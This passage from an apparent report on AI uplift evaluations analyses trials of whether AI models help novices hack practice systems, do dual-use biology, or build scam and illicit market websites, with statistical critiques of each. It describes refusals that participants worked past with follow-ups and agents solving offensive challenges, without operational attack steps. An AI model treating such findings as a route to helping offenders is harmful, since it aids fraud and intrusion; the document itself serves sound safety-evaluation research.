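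Such errors distort measured uplift even if they affect both groups equally. Suppose a scorer passes 90 per cent of working sites and 10 per cent of broken ones. True success rates of 10 and 28 per cent would appear as about 18 and 32 per cent. The difference between the groups would shrink from 18 points to about 14, and the ratio from 2.8 to about 1.8. Human reviewers should therefore recheck a sample of sites from both groups, without knowing which participants had AI.

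A proxy can also become too easy. In May 2025, the best general-purpose model that Lu and colleagues tested passed 27.8 per cent of their tests. By January 2026, *INFINITEWEB* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported 81.2 per cent for the coding agent Codex running GPT-5. The two teams ran the tests separately, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Once an agent can build the whole site unaided, nearly everyone with AI may succeed, and the uplift difference then depends almost entirely on how many people succeed without AI. A trial that compared two such agents would find no difference in success, even if one were much quicker or cheaper to use.

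Researchers therefore need to record time and cost as well. The best model in Tran and colleagues' test took 76 minutes and about $12 per application. Comparing times only among people who finish would be misleading, because AI may help slower people finish, which would raise the average. Researchers should also count how often participants needed help from another person, since a beginner who succeeds only after five calls to an expert could not have run the site alone. They should test security separately, which Tran and colleagues did not do. For the market stand-in, professional testers could try to take dummy money from other users' accounts.

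### Finishing a site without understanding it

People who let an agent write a site may be unable to repair it later. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) studied this in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used a coding agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, everyone answered 12 questions about their own code and had 20 minutes to add new features with only the chatbot to help.

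The agent users finished the first version faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. When adding features, they did only slightly better than the chatbot users, despite starting from better code. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent users did worse than the chatbot users. This adjusted result is weaker evidence than the others because the tools affected the first version, so random assignment no longer guarantees that students with equally good first versions are otherwise alike.

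The experiment does not measure uplift, because both groups had AI. The game also has no accounts or money to manage, and an offender would normally still have the agent when something broke. Removing the agent shows how dependent the builder has become, which matters if the provider closes the account or the agent cannot find the fault. An uplift trial could give each AI user two faults to repair, one with the agent and one without.

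In the study, 25 of the 27 agent users copied the task's criteria into their requests at least once. An offender has no list of criteria and must work out what the site needs, so participants in an uplift trial should get a goal, such as a shop that several sellers can use, rather than a full specification. Researchers can still score the result against a hidden list, as Balepur and colleagues did.

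### Time, motivation and outside help

A time limit can create uplift by itself. If everyone without AI needed ten hours to build a site and everyone with it needed two, the success rates in a five-hour trial would be 0 per cent without AI and 100 per cent with it. Real operators may have weeks. Allowing several days and recording when each person finishes would be better, because readers could then compare the groups at any deadline. But a longer trial gives people more opportunity to break the rules, and the model may change before the trial ends. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. Researchers should therefore ask the provider to keep one version available throughout.

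*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations on chemical and biological weapons, warns that proper incentives may greatly affect performance. A bonus for a working site would bring students' motivation closer to a scammer's, but it would also tempt those assigned to work without AI to use it secretly. Some of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed recommend letting participants admit to this after the trial without penalty. The reward also must not pressure people to take part. Balepur and colleagues offered course credit, with an alternative assignment of the same length for students who preferred not to join the study.

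Whether participants should be allowed to ask one another for help depends on which kind of offender they represent. Romero-Severson and colleagues kept participants apart because they had a lone actor in mind, but a scammer in a compound can ask colleagues, and many cybercriminals can ask on forums. If participants can talk, those with AI may pass its answers to those without, and the researchers will underestimate uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of random assignment to the way participants influence one another, which here means assigning whole teams to work with or without AI. That requires more participants, who are hard to recruit. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable red teams.

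### Safeguards and ethics review

Models are unlikely to refuse to build a bookshop website, so a trial with a harmless proxy like this measures the help available to an offender whom the safeguards do not stop. Evaluators can estimate refusal rates separately by asking models for phishing pages. They cannot just multiply the uplift by the share of requests that get through, because someone who is refused may give up, switch to another product or continue without AI. To find out which, researchers could add a group whose assistant declines some requests at random, and watch what those participants do.

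A review board for research on people approved the study by Romero-Severson and colleagues, who recommend such a review even where no rule requires it. For a website trial, the board would have to think carefully about consent. Participants may behave differently if they know that the bookshop represents a drug market, but without knowing this they have not really agreed to take part in research on crime. One compromise is to explain the purpose afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

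The board would also have to consider what the researchers may publish. An account of exactly where beginners get stuck, and what helps them continue, could help offenders as well as developers. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommends consulting an advisory board of subject experts on such risks. The researchers could then publish enough for readers to interpret the result and share the sensitive details only with people approved to see them.

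## Randomised trials with human participants

Nobody has published a trial in which people build an illicit website, so the nearest evidence is about hacking. Novice hackers also depend on code they cannot write themselves, and researchers can test them lawfully by having them attack computers set up to be vulnerable. Two hacking studies and two biology studies, all from 2026, compare people working with and without AI. Much of the apparent contradiction between their results comes from differences in what the researchers counted as success.

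### Hacking with chatbots

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned the larger hacking trial from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, set 157 people "capture the flag" challenges, in which participants break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden text as proof. The challenges covered networks, operating systems and software flaws, and formed three attack chains, each simulating a whole operation. Half of the participants had no AI, and the rest could use chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants ranged from novices to people with some cybersecurity background.

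Almost no one completed the harder chains, with or without AI. People with AI did better on the easiest chain, where novices gained 18 percentage points, but most estimates across chains and skill groups were not statistically significant.

"No significant uplift" means something different in each case. On the easiest chain, the trial was too small to rule out a large effect. If 40 novices in each group had succeeded at rates of, say, 20 and 38 per cent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 38 points. That range includes both no effect and a near tripling of the novices' success rate.

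The harder chains are more informative because the uplift difference cannot exceed the success rate with AI. If none of 78 people with AI completes a chain, the true success rate is probably below 4 per cent, and so is the uplift. A few successes would raise this limit slightly, but the trial is still fairly strong evidence that 2025 chatbots did not enable people like these to carry out the harder attacks in eight hours.

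AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that the chatbots gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, more than they improved performance throughout. Novices who completed a challenge finished 2.2 times as fast with AI. That difference was not significant either, and it may understate the time saved because it covers only people who finished.

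Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those, or a fifth of all AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured how much chatbots helped with their safeguards in place. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who did not would not show how much the safeguards hindered them, because people who get further into an attack are more likely to ask for something a model will refuse.

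### Novices with AI-written code

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, was a smaller study that found a clearer benefit. "Script kiddie" is slang for an attacker with little skill who runs programs that others have written. Che, Poveda and colleagues designed eight hacking tasks that such a person might realistically try, divided each into steps, and had experts check that people could complete them. Then 38 novices made 101 attempts, some with code written by mid-2025 models and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 1.71).

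The researchers also estimated the effect separately for each of the eight tasks and combined the results. They used the common-language effect size, the probability that a randomly chosen attempt with the code gets further than a randomly chosen attempt without it. A value of 0.5 means no difference. The combined estimate was 0.59, but its interval, 0.46 to 0.72, includes 0.5, so the result was not significant.

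Both estimates favour the code. Che and colleagues attribute the uncertainty of the second to having only eight tasks, but each task's result was also imprecise, with only about 13 attempts per task. The code group completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference and each task were equally likely to favour either group, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7 per cent of the time, so the result is only suggestive.

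The first analysis is good evidence that the code helped on these eight tasks, though 101 attempts by 38 people provide less information than one attempt each by 101 people would. The second deserves more weight for predicting the benefit on a new task, because the benefit may vary between tasks and eight tasks provide little evidence of how much.

### Getting further without finishing

Aguirre and colleagues counted completed operations, while Che and colleagues counted steps. These measures can give quite different results even when the same people do the same task.

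Suppose an operation has six steps. Without AI, 80 per cent of the people who reach each of the first five steps complete it, but only 5 per cent complete the last, which is the bottleneck. One AI product raises the completion rate for each of the first five steps to 95 per cent and leaves the last unchanged. Another raises only the rate for the last step, to 50 per cent.

| | Average steps completed, out of 6 | People who complete the operation |
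|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2.7 | 1.6% |
| AI that helps with the first five steps | 4.3 | 3.9% |
| AI that helps with the last step | 2.9 | 16.4% |

The second product adds about 15 successful operations per hundred people and the first adds only about two, even though the first produces a much larger gain in steps (1.6 against 0.1). In a trial with 78 people in each group, the expected result is one success without AI and three with the first product, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

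Hong and colleagues saw this pattern in their laboratory trial, in which 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on tasks that model the production of a virus. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of the people with AI completed each one except the final step of one task. Yet people with AI were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks, which only nine of the 153 did. AI helped more people start and get further, as it did for the novices in the RAND trial, but almost everyone got stuck near the end.

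Completed operations should therefore be the main outcome, but steps are worth recording too, because people who get stuck at a late step with one model may get past it with the next. The number of steps depends on how researchers divide the task. An AI that helps beginners get started will appear more useful if researchers split the early stages into many small steps than if they count those stages as one. Aguirre and colleagues recommend measuring uplift at the bottlenecks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks. This requires knowing where the bottlenecks are, and researchers can learn little about the later ones from a trial in which nearly everyone fails early.

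### The same challenges with coding agents

The RAND trial's results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a process hung.

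The re-test shows that the trial's result can't be taken to mean that the harder attacks will stay out of novices' reach. The trial's finding about chatbots in 2025 still stands, but the re-test used newer models and ran them as an agent instead of a chatbot. It does not show how much each change contributed to the different result.

The second change suggests that the trial may have understated the risk even at the time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, so coding agents were already in wide use. A well-informed novice could have tried an agent during those months, while the trial's participants had chatbots.

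Hacking contests changed just as abruptly. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag contest at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco. In 2025, only the winning team came close to solving every challenge. In 2026, 16 teams solved all of them, and the top ten had fully automated the work. The contestants were presumably skilled, so the results support the finding about what agents can do but don't show what novices can do with them.

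The re-test had no control group, but this is a minor weakness. Almost none of the earlier participants without AI could complete the harder chains in eight hours, and a new control group of similar people would hardly have done much better. Comparing the agents with the earlier group is reasonable as long as the challenges remain the same.

A more important limitation is that no novices took part. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges, but researchers operated the agent. A novice would have to install it, describe the goal, and notice when it is stuck. The conclusion is plausible given how little the researchers did, and they point out that a chatbot can help with the installation, but they did not test whether novices could solve the challenges.

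*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) comes closer to such a test, with one participant. A computer science student who was new to hacking used an agentic security tool and solved four of five challenges. The student was also one of the two researchers, had about six years of experience operating and engineering computer systems, and worked on the project for almost a year. The researchers compared the student with 29 people who had tried challenges from the same contest without that tool, but most of them rated themselves intermediate or better, so the comparison does not show how a similar newcomer would have done without it. The case shows that a newcomer can make good use of an agent, but it does not estimate uplift.

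The targets in the re-test were also passive, so no one was watching for the attack or trying to stop it. AISI's own tests of AI models have the same limitation, because they use small, undefended networks and start after the attacker has got in. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's warning that such results do not show how models would perform against defended business systems. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who can detect and counter an attack, though they admit that these tests would cost more and that the outcome would depend on the defenders' skill.

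The researchers also noticed a model exploiting progress another model had left on a target, which saved it time and money. They present this as a security risk, since real systems may still be open from an earlier break-in. It is also a flaw in the test, because at least one attempt did not start from a clean system. Restoring every target between attempts would fix this and probably not change the overall result.

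### Two biology studies with different results

The contrast between two biology trials is more puzzling. Hong and colleagues found no significant gain from AI in completing their main laboratory tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Both teams used models from around the middle of 2025.

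Zhang and colleagues gave their participants eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities or social sciences, answered short and multiple-choice questions over two months, using AI for some questions and not for others. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on longer coding problems, usually one each, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problem.

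The figure of 4.16 is easy to misread, because it is an odds ratio. The odds of an event with probability p are

odds = p / (1 − p)

and an odds ratio divides the odds with AI by the odds without. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The uplift ratio, as defined earlier, was therefore about 3.5, and the uplift difference was about 12 points. An odds ratio of 4.16 could equally describe a rise from 50 to 81 per cent, for which the uplift ratio is only 1.6. Gupta and colleagues, in their comparison of earlier studies, list the result simply as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, and readers will naturally take that to mean that people got four times as many answers right.

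The laboratory result also looks different in relative and absolute terms. For completion of the main sequence, the ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled a small chance of success. The interval for the difference was roughly −9 to 6 percentage points, which makes a large increase in the number of successful novices unlikely.

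The studies can be compared more fairly on single tasks than on the full sequence. Pooling all five laboratory tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Converting the computer-based study's odds ratio to a ratio of success rates, assuming 5 per cent accuracy without AI, gives an interval of about 2.4 to 5.3. The two intervals overlap slightly. AI probably did help more in the computer-based study, but the difference is smaller than "no gain" and "4.16 times" suggest.

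Part of the remaining gap must come from manual work. An AI can fully answer a question about biology, but participants in the laboratory had to handle cells themselves and keep them alive. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video shows what a careful movement looks like.

Bad advice seems to have been another cause. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had frequently been wrong. For one task, a mid-2025 model recommended both the wrong materials and the wrong method, while a 2026 model gets both right. This weakens the view that novices lack a practical feel for laboratory work that no text can give them. If wrong answers were stopping many of them, better models may remove the obstacle. The reanalysis does not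 show how many more would have finished with good advice, since they could still have failed at the lab work.

The participants also varied in how well they used the AI. In the laboratory study, four in ten people with AI never uploaded a picture, though a model might have spotted a problem in one. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In the computer-based study, models working alone often outperformed novices who used them. The novices probably rejected some correct answers or did not ask for help in the most useful way. More practice might have raised uplift in both studies.

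One set of problems done at the computer showed no uplift. Participants with AI scored 53 per cent on a long virology problem and those without it scored 58, a difference well within chance. In this set, unlike the others, everyone had received the published paper that describes the central method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI had less to add because participants could read about the method instead of searching for it. This explanation is a guess after the fact, and they also left out part of the instructions by mistake. Still, it illustrates how much measured uplift can depend on what the comparison group already has, and a paper that sets out the method gives some of the same help that a kit gives someone building a website.

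The computer-based study also has weaknesses. Its ten non-technical participants supplied most of the answers, so a few unusual people could have shifted the result. They alternated between conditions in a fixed pattern, not a random one, and some participants had tested language models before, unlike an ordinary novice. The laboratory trial was stricter. An independent statistician ran the random assignment, everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group, and the assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

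The two teams also handled safeguards differently. Hong and colleagues used models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so refusals are unlikely to explain their low uplift. Zhang and colleagues used models with safeguards and state that 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. This figure could overstate how easily participants did so, because anyone who met a refusal and did not mention it would count as having had no difficulty. Participants in the RAND trial met refusals much more often, which may reflect different questions, models or ways of counting.

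### How quickly results age

All of these trials tested AI models that newer ones have since replaced. One of the laboratory trial's co-authors notes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants could switch to some of them as they appeared, so the AI being tested changed partway through. The study cost $1.9 million and needed a team of four for more than a year. The participants finished in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026.

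Uplift can differ considerably between models of the same generation. Gupta and colleagues list an earlier weapons-related trial in which the uplift ratio was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

If a trial shows that AI helps, later models will probably help at least as much, unless developers tighten the safeguards or the tools available without AI catch up. But a finding of little or no uplift can become outdated with the next model release. For example, the RAND trial's most reassuring finding was that almost nobody completed the harder chains, and the agents undermined it within months.

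The co-author proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. Most of the cost is in setting up the trial and recruiting people, so adding another model is comparatively easy. Another option is a continuous trial that keeps recruiting as new models appear. According to METR's post, the six-monthly plan works only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot take it back, so a trial that finds a danger six months later comes too late.

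Researchers can also compare a new model with an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 for the same task. They had eight hours to speed up a program for adapting AI models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

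Evaluators could use a series of such trials to keep an old result useful. If people work twice as fast with one model as without AI, and 1.8 times as fast with its successor as with that model, the successor should make them about 3.6 times as fast as people without AI. This works only if the task and the kind of participant stay the same, and the uncertainty grows with each added trial. It also works better for speed than for success rates, because once 90 per cent of novices succeed with the older model, the newer one can raise the rate by at most 10 percentage points.

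Hacking tests become too easy for AI models, just as website benchmarks do. In 2026, AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had completed both of its simulated networks, the first in six of ten attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in three. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have since beaten the hardest network AISI had built. That network imitates the systems of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). By the time researchers have recruited enough participants for an uplift trial, the tasks they planned to use may no longer distinguish one model from the next.

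### From hacking and biology to websites

Building a website resembles the computer-based biology problems in that the AI's output is most of the product. A novice needs no manual skill to use code, and an agent can run it for them. Mistakes also tend to show sooner than in a laboratory. A novice can see within seconds that a page has failed to load and ask the agent to fix it, while someone growing cells may wait days to learn that the cells have died. But a website also resembles the attack chains, because all of its essential parts have to work together.

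AI will probably help more with building websites than it did with the tasks in the RAND trial. Models have learned from far more ordinary web code than attack code, and by January 2026 an agent could pass about four-fifths of the tests in one website benchmark without human help. Refusals will probably also matter less, because an anonymous market uses mostly the same code as a lawful shop.

The easier baseline, however, limits how much AI can raise the success rate. Almost nobody could complete the harder attack chains without AI, so uplift could reach nearly 100 percentage points once agents could do the work. If 60 per cent of novices can put up a convincing scam page with a tutorial or a kit, AI can add at most 40 points, however capable it is. Its main contribution there might be speed, as someone who would have succeeded anyway gets the page online in minutes instead of days.

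Building a market that holds its customers' money is more like the harder attack chains. Few novices could program one from scratch, and a coding agent might help them build most of it. Nobody has tested this, and the hacking trials cannot be used to estimate the effect. But if AI greatly affects success in building any kind of illicit website, it is more likely to do so for these complex sites than for simple scam pages. Ready-made market software would reduce that effect too.

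In the trial closest to this situation, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT and some training for data-science tasks outside their skills (*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*). Of the 573 participants, those with ChatGPT scored higher on three tasks than those without, but lower than professional data scientists. Afterwards, they were no better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT.

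However, the consultants were well-educated professionals, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Agents can now build many websites unaided, which leaves the user less to contribute. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and left most decisions about how to do it to the agent. People in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, so non-programmers can get working code from an agent. The uplift is unknown, because these people had chosen to use the product and nobody measured what they could have built without it.

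The hacking studies lacked defenders, and a trial that stops when the site first works has a similar gap because it leaves out hosting bans and police seizures. Such a trial could overstate AI's value to an operator whose site would be taken down within a week. It could also understate that value, because it would miss the help a scammer gets from an agent that can rebuild a seized site in an hour.

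## How starting skill changes the result

An average uplift figure can hide large differences between people. One hypothesis is that AI helps novices most, a pattern researchers call skill-levelling, because it supplies knowledge that experts already have. The rival hypothesis is that AI helps skilled people most, because users have to know what to ask for and recognise a wrong answer. Coding assistants would mostly create new offenders under the first hypothesis and mostly make capable offenders more productive under the second.

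### Evidence from ordinary work and study

Research on lawful work supports both hypotheses. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper on AI study materials, cites a study of online sales in which inexperienced agents gained nearly six times as much from AI as experienced ones. It also cites a study in which consultants reached the correct answer less often with AI than without it when the task was beyond the model's ability. The paper suggests that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger users when its output is reliable or carries expertise that weaker users lack, but widens the gap or makes people do worse when users must decide which advice to accept.

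Two experiments with learners fit the multiplying hypothesis better. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 318 university students. Those with more prior knowledge, or from higher-ranked universities, were more likely to use the AI actively and critically, and tended to benefit more. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), novices gained a lot if they were good at drawing knowledge out of the AI, and much less otherwise. But both experiments measured learning, and someone can get a working website from an AI without learning anything.

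Results on finished work can be misleading too. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI often came close to or surpassed human experts on biology problems. But AI would narrow the gap between novices and experts only if the experts gained less from the same AI.

### Novices and technical participants in RAND's trial

In the hacking trial by Aguirre and colleagues, novices' completion of the easiest attack chain rose by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for technical participants. Novices also sped up more, by 2.2-fold compared with 1.4-fold. Both comparisons suggest that AI narrows the skill gap, but the speed gains were not statistically significant, and neither were most of the completion estimates. The researchers call the evidence for higher uplift among novices "limited".

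The 13-point gap between the two gains is even less certain than either gain by itself. Suppose each skill group had 40 people with AI and 40 without, and completion rose from 20 to 38 per cent among novices and from 50 to 55 per cent among technical participants. The 95 per cent interval for the gap would run from about −16 to 42 points, so the true gain could be larger for technical participants.

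The speed figures cover only people who finished. They probably understate the gain from AI more for novices than for technical participants, because more of the novices needed AI to finish.

The novices' gains came mostly on the first questions of each chain. AI would be expected to close the gap between skill groups there, because technical participants already know the basics that a chatbot can explain. The trial could not show whether AI also closes the gap on harder work, because almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains.

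### Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale

The harder chains illustrate a floor effect. When a task is so difficult that nearly everyone fails, people can improve considerably without changing the success rate. A ceiling effect occurs when nearly everyone already succeeds. If 95 per cent of experts succeed without AI, their success rate can rise by only 5 percentage points, however much easier the AI makes the work.

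Both effects can make equal help look unequal. In the invented example below, AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by nine.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 8% | 7 points | 8.3 |
| Intermediate users | 25% | 75% | 50 points | 3.0 |
| Experts | 80% | 97% | 17 points | 1.2 |

Novices gain far more than experts when gains are measured as ratios. If gains are measured as differences, experts gain more than twice as much as novices, and intermediate users gain the most. A researcher could therefore use the same results to argue that assistants level differences in skill or multiply them, depending on the scale. Estimating how many more people can build an illicit site requires the differences and the number of people at each skill level.

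*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants had to find the root cause of a problem. Without AI, 49.5 per cent of the less educated and 64.7 per cent of the more educated succeeded. With AI, 84.1 and 88.1 per cent did, so the gap fell from 15 points to 4. The less educated gained significantly more in percentage points, but the failure rate fell by about two-thirds in both groups, so on that scale AI helped them almost equally. The more educated also had less room to improve. However, the gap also narrowed in scores for writing and content, which have more room at the top than a yes-or-no result, so a ceiling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

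To reduce both effects, researchers can give everyone several tasks, ranging from a simple page that novices can finish to a shop with accounts and payments that experts might fail to build.

### How luck can look like levelling

Che and colleagues report that, among novice hackers who completed tasks both with and without AI-written code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. The paper's abstract mentions no correction for regression to the mean, the tendency of people with extreme scores to score closer to the average next time. Without a correction, some or all of the 47 per cent could be due to chance.

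Suppose 100 novices attempt one hacking task without AI and a similar one with AI, and the AI makes no difference. Half are skilled enough to complete three steps on average, and the other half complete five on average. On each attempt, luck adds or removes one step with equal probability. Without AI, 25 people complete two steps, 50 complete four and 25 complete six.

The 25 lowest scorers are less skilled people who had bad luck, and the 25 highest are more skilled people who had good luck. On the second task, luck evens out within each group, so the lowest scorers average three steps and the highest five, which shrinks the gap from four steps to two. A researcher who ranked people by their first score would report that using AI had helped the weaker performers close half the gap, even though AI had no effect. If the researcher instead compared the lowest scorers' second average with the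 top scorers' original six steps, the gap would still appear to have closed by a quarter.

More generally, if scores are equally spread out on both tasks and r is the correlation between two attempts without AI, then

expected share of the gap that closes by chance = 1 − r

A correlation of 0.53 would produce the whole 47 per cent through regression to the mean. The real correlation could easily be that low, because the 38 novices made fewer than three attempts each on average, and the eight tasks differed. Regression to the mean does not affect the study's main estimate, a gain of 0.88 steps, because that estimate does not rank people by an unaided score.

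Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring skill in a separate test and then randomly assigning people to work with or without AI, so that luck in the test affects both groups equally. They could also have some participants do two tasks without AI, measure how much the gap between weaker and stronger participants shrinks, and subtract that amount from the apparent levelling with AI. In the root-cause experiment, education served the same purpose as a separate test because it did not depend on how well people did in the experiment.

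### A contest with AI teams and human teams

A much larger set of results comes from NeuroGrid, a three-day hacking contest in November 2025. Hack The Box, a company that trains hackers and security staff, compared 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams in its *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* (2026). Each team attempted at least one of 36 challenges. The company reported that the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams. This ratio fell to 2.84 in the top quarter of teams, 2.3 in the top tenth and 1.69 in the top twentieth.

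Journalists drew opposite conclusions about which teams AI helped most. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, whereas SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) emphasised speed. According to Hack The Box's press release, lower-performing AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower than human teams and often got stuck in unproductive loops, while elite AI teams were about four times as fast as elite human ones.

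These findings are compatible, because a weak team can solve more challenges with AI and still take longer to solve them. The company also measured speed only among teams that solved a challenge, so slow teams that succeeded because of AI would raise the AI teams' typical time. "Hinders" is therefore too strong. The speed figures are also in dispute. The company reports that AI teams were 43 per cent faster across all teams that solved at least one challenge, but Help Net Security describes them as marginally slower.

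The solve rates are weaker evidence of levelling than they seem. The company divided teams into tiers by their final ranking, which already reflected any help from AI, so a weak team that AI lifted into the top 5% would count as elite. Ranking by results also limits how large an advantage AI teams can show in the top tier. If every team in that tier had solved at least 24 of the 36 challenges, the average AI team there could have solved at most 1.5 times as many as the average human team.

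The 3.2 is also an average of the ratios for each challenge, so challenges that few human teams solved can raise it sharply. For example, if one challenge is solved by 40 per cent of AI teams and 20 per cent of human teams, and another by 4 per cent of AI teams and 0.5 per cent of human teams, the ratios are 2 and 8. Their average is 5, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only about twice the human teams' rate. In addition, 517 of the 958 human teams solved nothing, perhaps because some hardly tried. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27 per cent with AI and 16 per cent without, a ratio of only 1.7.

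Teams chose whether to enter with AI, so nobody can tell how much of the AI teams' advantage came from the agents and how much from existing skill or motivation. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* describes a similar problem in a 2026 contest. Teams with agent accounts made up 17 of the top 25 but only 16 of the next 75. This could mean that agents help skilled teams most, or that skilled teams were the first to adopt them. The company acknowledges that the association does not prove agents caused the better results.

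### Trials with programmers

Ordinary programming is closer to building a website than hacking is, and *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarises several trials of AI assistance in it. In three company trials with 4,867 developers in total, AI assistance increased completed tasks by 26 per cent, with larger gains among junior staff. At a bank, the programmers who were less proficient in the programming language benefited most. But in a trial of 96 Google developers, senior participants were faster with AI than junior ones. On balance, these results suggest that AI narrows the skill gap, although even a junior developer is far more skilled than most people who have never programmed.

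Borg and colleagues ran an experiment with 151 people, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, and the median time was 30.7 per cent shorter for those who used AI. The researchers had put people who already preferred AI in the AI group, so this comparison was not randomised. In the second phase, which was randomised, other developers extended the resulting code without AI to test whether AI-assisted code was easier to maintain. The researchers found no significant difference.

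The first phase suggests that experience with AI may have mattered at least as much as experience with Java, the language of the application. For habitual AI users, the estimated time saving was about 56 per cent. Going from beginner to advanced in Java saved an estimated 21 per cent, with an interval from a 60 per cent saving to a 34 per cent increase. But habitual users may have differed in other ways. About half of all participants also took breaks, so the researchers had to rely on many people's own estimates of their working time.

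Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomised the use of AI. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half had a chatbot that could write the complete solution. The chatbot group was not significantly faster, but all 26 finished, compared with 22 of the 26 without AI. If AI had no effect on completion, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

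People who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap appeared at every level of experience, but only four participants had less than four years of experience, far too few to test whether AI helps less skilled people catch up with more skilled ones.

In an earlier pilot with 20 people, 90 per cent of those with AI finished both tasks, compared with 60 per cent of those without it. Several people in the group without AI struggled with ordinary features of the programming language, and Shen and Tamkin added hints about those features for the main study. The completion gap fell from 30 percentage points to 15, and the significant time saving disappeared. The pilot was small, so this may be partly chance, but the change suggests that some of AI's benefit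 was basic knowledge that a short instruction sheet could also provide. People who lack this knowledge would gain more than others from both AI and the sheet.

### Measuring skill before the trial

Studies have used "novice" for very different people. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta tested whether its model Llama 3 helped 62 of its employees with hacking, and sorted them by self-reported experience into 31 experts and 31 novices. Anyone with no professional or competitive hacking experience and no relevant qualification counted as a novice. An experienced software engineer could therefore be a novice in this study but might be an expert in a trial about websites.

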